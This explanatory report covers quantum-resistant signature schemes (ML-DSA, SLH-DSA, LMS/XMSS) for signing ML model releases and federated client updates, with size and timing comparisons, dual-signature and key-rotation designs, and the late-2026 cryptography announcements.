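On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard for resisting quantum computers. The results include a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that at the sizes used in practice the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

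An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 10 × (log₂ n)². At n = 128, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2⁴⁹⁰. The new attack is faster only when n is above about 1,000.

Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in these lattices over the long run.

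The second announcement concerned a separate discovery that remains unpublished. On 2 December, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity (ONCD, NSA and CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

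On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them.

Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the algorithms, described the attack or said what it would cost. Whitehouse declined to say whether the attack involves quantum computers. Outsiders, including Valsorda, have tried to infer the algorithms from the NSA's advice, but their guesses conflict and no agency has confirmed any of them. The NSA advises operators to remove several algorithms, including some used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA does not describe these algorithms as broken, and that none was approved for the most sensitive US systems.

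The office can plan its next step without knowing the answer. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST seems to have expressed confidence only about the published lattice work. But Anthropic and OpenAI state that their unpublished findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards either. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

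### Four kinds of signature

ECDSA, a common signature scheme, relies on elliptic curves. The signer multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number and publishes the result, and a forger would have to recover the secret number from that result. A large quantum computer could do this, and could also break RSA, an older scheme that is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number.

ML-DSA's security relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. Two exact equations with two unknowns are easy to solve. If each equation is slightly off, the errors grow as the solver combines them, and with more than a thousand unknowns no known method is fast enough. A forger could also look for unusually small solutions to a related set of exact equations, but this appears to be just as hard.

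Hash-based schemes need only a secure hash function. To sign a bit, the office picks two secret numbers and publishes their hashes. It reveals the first number to sign a 0, or the second to sign a 1. A forger would have to find a number whose hash matches a published one. The office can safely use each pair only once, because signing a 0 and later a 1 would reveal both numbers. A hash tree combines many of these one-time keys, and its root serves as the public key.

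LMS and XMSS are stateful, so the signer has to keep a counter of the one-time keys it has used. If the office restored its signing computer from a backup, the counter would return to an earlier value and the computer might use a key twice. NIST therefore requires hardware that never exports the private key. SLH-DSA avoids the counter by having so many keys that accidental reuse is very unlikely to help a forger, but its signatures are larger.

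Commey and Crosby (2025), in *PQS-BFL*, measured the first three schemes in the table on a desktop computer, SLH-DSA under its earlier name SPHINCS+.

| Scheme | Security rests on | Signature size | Use for releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Elliptic curves | 71 bytes | Most devices support it, but a large quantum computer would break it |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattices | 3,309 bytes | Fast, and also suits client updates |
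| SLH-DSA, small version | A hash function | 7,856 bytes | Suits long-lived devices and infrequent releases |
| LMS and XMSS | A hash function | About 1,500 to 2,800 bytes | Suit infrequent releases if the signer never loses count |

The stateful schemes fit firmware well because manufacturers sign it rarely and under tight control. With 1,024 one-time keys, the office could sign four releases a year for 256 years. But the TUF timestamp role, which signs once a day, would use them up in less than three years.

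### One release and 10,000 client updates

The extra size hardly matters for a model release, because an ML-DSA-65 signature adds about 0.003% to a 100 MB model. Signing with SLH-DSA takes 132 milliseconds, which is too short to notice when releases are months apart.

Client updates need far more signatures. If 10,000 clients take part in a round, the server receives and checks this much, assuming it uses one processor core:

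| Scheme | Signatures per round | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 0.7 MB | 1.5 s |
| ML-DSA-65 | 33 MB | 5.4 s |
| SLH-DSA, small version | 79 MB | 36 s |

If each update is 4 MB, the updates total 40 GB, so even 79 MB of signatures adds only 0.2%. The increase is much greater on a blockchain, where the 10,000 hashes take up 0.32 MB and the ML-DSA-65 signatures would make the record about 100 times larger. After 1,000 rounds, every voting member would store 33 GB of signatures. The members could instead record one hash of all the signatures in a round and keep the signatures elsewhere.

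Commey and Crosby tested ML-DSA-65 in a complete federated system. Clients signed a hash of each update and sent both to a program on a simulated Ethereum blockchain. Three clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 99.2% with ML-DSA-65, 99.1% with ECDSA and 99.3% without signatures. These differences are too small to matter, since a signature does not change the update. A training round took 9.0 seconds with ML-DSA-65 and 8.1 seconds with ECDSA. Signing and checking an update took just over a millisecond, so slower blockchain transactions probably caused most of the gap.

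The blockchain results are less reliable. Ethereum has no built-in way to check ML-DSA signatures, so Commey and Crosby estimated the cost at about nine times that of ECDSA. Their cost per client falls to exactly three-tenths with 10 clients and one-tenth with 30, although checking one signature should cost the same however many clients there are. They give the average transaction time as 4.8 seconds in the summary but 0.03 to 0.37 seconds in the results. They acknowledge that a blockchain that relies on older signatures could remain the weak point.

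### Two signatures of different kinds

The office could sign each release with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A forger would then have to break both the lattice problem behind ML-DSA and the hash function behind SLH-DSA. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Together the two signatures take up about 11 kB, and checking both takes around 4 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

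The scanner must insist on both. If it accepts either one, an attacker only has to break the weaker scheme.

TUF could achieve something similar with its threshold, because the three targets keys can use different signature schemes. If one uses ECDSA, one ML-DSA and one SLH-DSA, and scanners require two valid signatures, breaking a single scheme is not enough to forge approval. The root, snapshot and timestamp keys need the same mix of schemes and threshold, or an attacker could forge those signatures instead.

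During a changeover, the office may have to add an ECDSA signature for old scanners that can check only that kind. This does not weaken newer scanners that ignore it, but the old ones gain no protection from the stronger signatures beside it. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once a device trusts no vulnerable keys.

### Making the algorithm replaceable

Since nobody knows which scheme will fail next, device makers need to be able to change schemes. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* treats this ability as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. For the consortium, the change would take three steps:

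1. The manufacturer sends scanners new checking software that supports ML-DSA, signed with the old scheme.
2. The root key holders sign a root file that lists the new keys.
3. Once the scanners have the new file, they stop accepting the old scheme altogether.

Skipping the third step leaves the scanners open to a downgrade attack, in which the attacker presents a signature forged under the old scheme. A scanner should use its own trusted settings, never the file it is checking, to decide which schemes to accept.

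Some devices cannot be updated to check a new kind of signature, because their checking program is in permanent memory. Manufacturers can still choose a cautious scheme, such as SLH-DSA, for new devices. The public key in the small version of SLH-DSA is 32 bytes, compared with 1,952 for ML-DSA-65, so it fits on a chip with very little permanent storage.

Buyers have reason to ask about this now. The NSA warns that the wrong purchase could lead to "costly hardware replacement", according to Matishak and Martin. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also advises listing all public-key algorithms in use and deciding what to do about equipment that cannot be patched. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Hospital scanners are not covered by that rule, but one bought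 in 2027 may well still be running in the late 2030s.

### What the signing tools support

Model-signing tools have yet to adopt quantum-resistant signatures. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool, from 2025, signs with ECDSA whether the office uses a long-lived key, a certificate or a keyless login, so the office cannot simply select ML-DSA. Sigstore has yet to make the switch too. This does not mean that the discovery of December 2026 affects OMS signatures.

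The office could add a second signature itself by signing the OMS manifest with OpenSSL or OpenSSH and distributing the result as a separate file. General-purpose software such as OpenSSL already supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. For OpenSSH, a program for secure remote logins, Valsorda recommends a new type of key that combines ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve scheme. Scanners would need their own code to check the second signature because the OMS tool would ignore it.

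### Judging old signatures by their date

Suppose somebody breaks ECDSA in 2032, and an investigator then finds a copy of release 7 with an ECDSA signature dated 2026. The signature is valid, but a forger could have made it after the break and backdated it. The same doubt would affect signed client updates, so Hospital 13 could claim that somebody had forged its signature on the poisoned update.

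A dated log entry can help show that an old signature is genuine. If the log contained the signature in 2026, when nobody could forge one, the signature is genuine unless somebody had stolen the key. But log operators sign their checkpoints too, and if they used ECDSA, a forger who can break it could also fake a checkpoint dated 2026.

The operator and witnesses can prevent this by signing the log's latest root with a post-quantum scheme before the old one fails. The hash tree links that root to every earlier entry, so a single new signature protects a million old ones. The original signers, some of whom may have lost their keys or closed down, don't have to sign again. If the operator waits until after the break, the new signature will still prevent later changes, but it cannot show which of the existing entries were genuine.
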